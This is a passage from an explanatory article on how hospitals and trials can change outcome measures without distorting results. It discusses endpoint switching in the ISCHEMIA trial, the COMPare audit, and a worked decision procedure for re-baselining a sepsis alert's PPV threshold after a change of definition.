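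People can still dispute a change of measure made under a written trigger. The protocol of ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart disease trial, allowed an independent panel to extend the follow-up or change the primary endpoint if events were rarer than expected. Eleven months before the trial was due to end, the primary endpoint was expanded from cardiovascular death or heart attack to five kinds of event, including some hospital admissions. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that a longer follow-up would have preserved the original question. In addition, the full 2012 protocol appeared on the public registry only after the change. A trigger is more convincing if it specifies one response and the hospital publishes it at launch.

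Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody foresaw when setting the triggers. *Bringing two worlds closer together* suggests linking reviews of quality indicators to updates of the guidelines behind them. But medicine doesn't change on a fixed schedule. The original SOFA score lasted 29 years, and if it had expired every three, it would have been reset repeatedly for no reason. It is better to set a date by which someone must renew or replace the measure, though a busy committee may renew it without looking closely.

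The people who approve a change should not know how it affects the score. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, asks three questions about any change during a trial: where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's own data, and who is deciding. Evans warns that investigators may have a "sense" of the result before a formal analysis because they see the patients. Hospital staff who see the alerts every day have the same problem. Even outsiders will know that SEP-1 is likely to raise the AUROC if they have read Dutta and colleagues' results. A panel that sees patients' charts but no scores is still less likely to choose a definition because of its effect on the score.

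A small set of permanent measures can preserve some continuity while the others change. For a sepsis alert, these might be deaths within 30 days, the number of alerts per nurse, and the model's scores on a fixed set of old cases. The hospital would still need the review of new cases that Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend. Problems show up slowly in death rates. If 12% of patients with an alert die within 30 days, a hospital would need about 2,030 such patients in each period to detect a rise to 15%.

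Publishing both the old and the new series lets readers see how changing the measure affected the results. However, two measures give people two chances to find a result they like. They also cause more false alarms. When nothing has changed, two independent tests at the 5% level will raise at least one false alarm in almost 10% of periods. Decisions therefore have to be based on one of the measures.

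A promise to publish is also weak if nobody checks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals that had all endorsed a guideline requiring authors to declare changed outcomes. Only 13.7% of the new outcomes were declared. The journals published 23 of the 58 correction letters the researchers sent them.

### Deciding what to do about the sepsis alert

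Take the earlier example, in which 29% of 1,000 recent alerts were correct under the old definition of sepsis and 20% under the new one. The hospital could decide in five steps:

1. State what the measure is for. Here it should show whether the alert leads nurses to patients who need treatment for sepsis. If an insurer or regulator requires a particular definition, the hospital must report that one too, whatever it uses for monitoring.
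2. Ask clinicians who haven't seen the scores to read the charts of the 110 patients with an alert whose label changed, and of a sample of patients without an alert.
3. Check whether the archive holds the scores and data needed to apply the new definition to the first year.
4. Choose one measure to trigger alarms, and set its limit from the first year's results.
5. Publish both series with the date of the change, and set a date to review the decision.

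The second and third steps largely determine the answer:

| What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The old definition matches the clinicians' judgement better | Keep the old measure and record why |
| The new definition is better, and the archive is complete | Replace the measure and recalculate past results |
| The new definition is better, but the archive is incomplete | Run both, with the old one in charge until the new one has about 290 true cases |
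| The clinicians can't agree, or each definition suits a different purpose | Run both, and name the one that triggers alarms |

In the third row, the old measure can still reveal a change in the model as long as the measure's flaws stay constant. If doctors have stopped ordering the tests it relies on, the old measure can no longer do this, and the hospital will have to depend on chart reviews and its permanent core in the meantime.

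Suppose the clinicians find sepsis in only 15 of the 100 patients whom the new definition dropped, the review of the other charts also supports the new definition, and the archive is complete. The hospital should then replace the measure. Relabelling the first-year alerts in the earlier example gave a PPV of 22%. The hospital's old minimum was 25%, five points below the original first-year PPV of 30%, so the new minimum should be 17%. The alert's current PPV of 20% is above that, and if its sensitivity has also held up, the hospital has no reason to retrain the model. If the hospital had used the current 20% as its baseline instead, the minimum would be 15%, and the PPV could fall seven points from its relabelled first-year level before anyone had to investigate.
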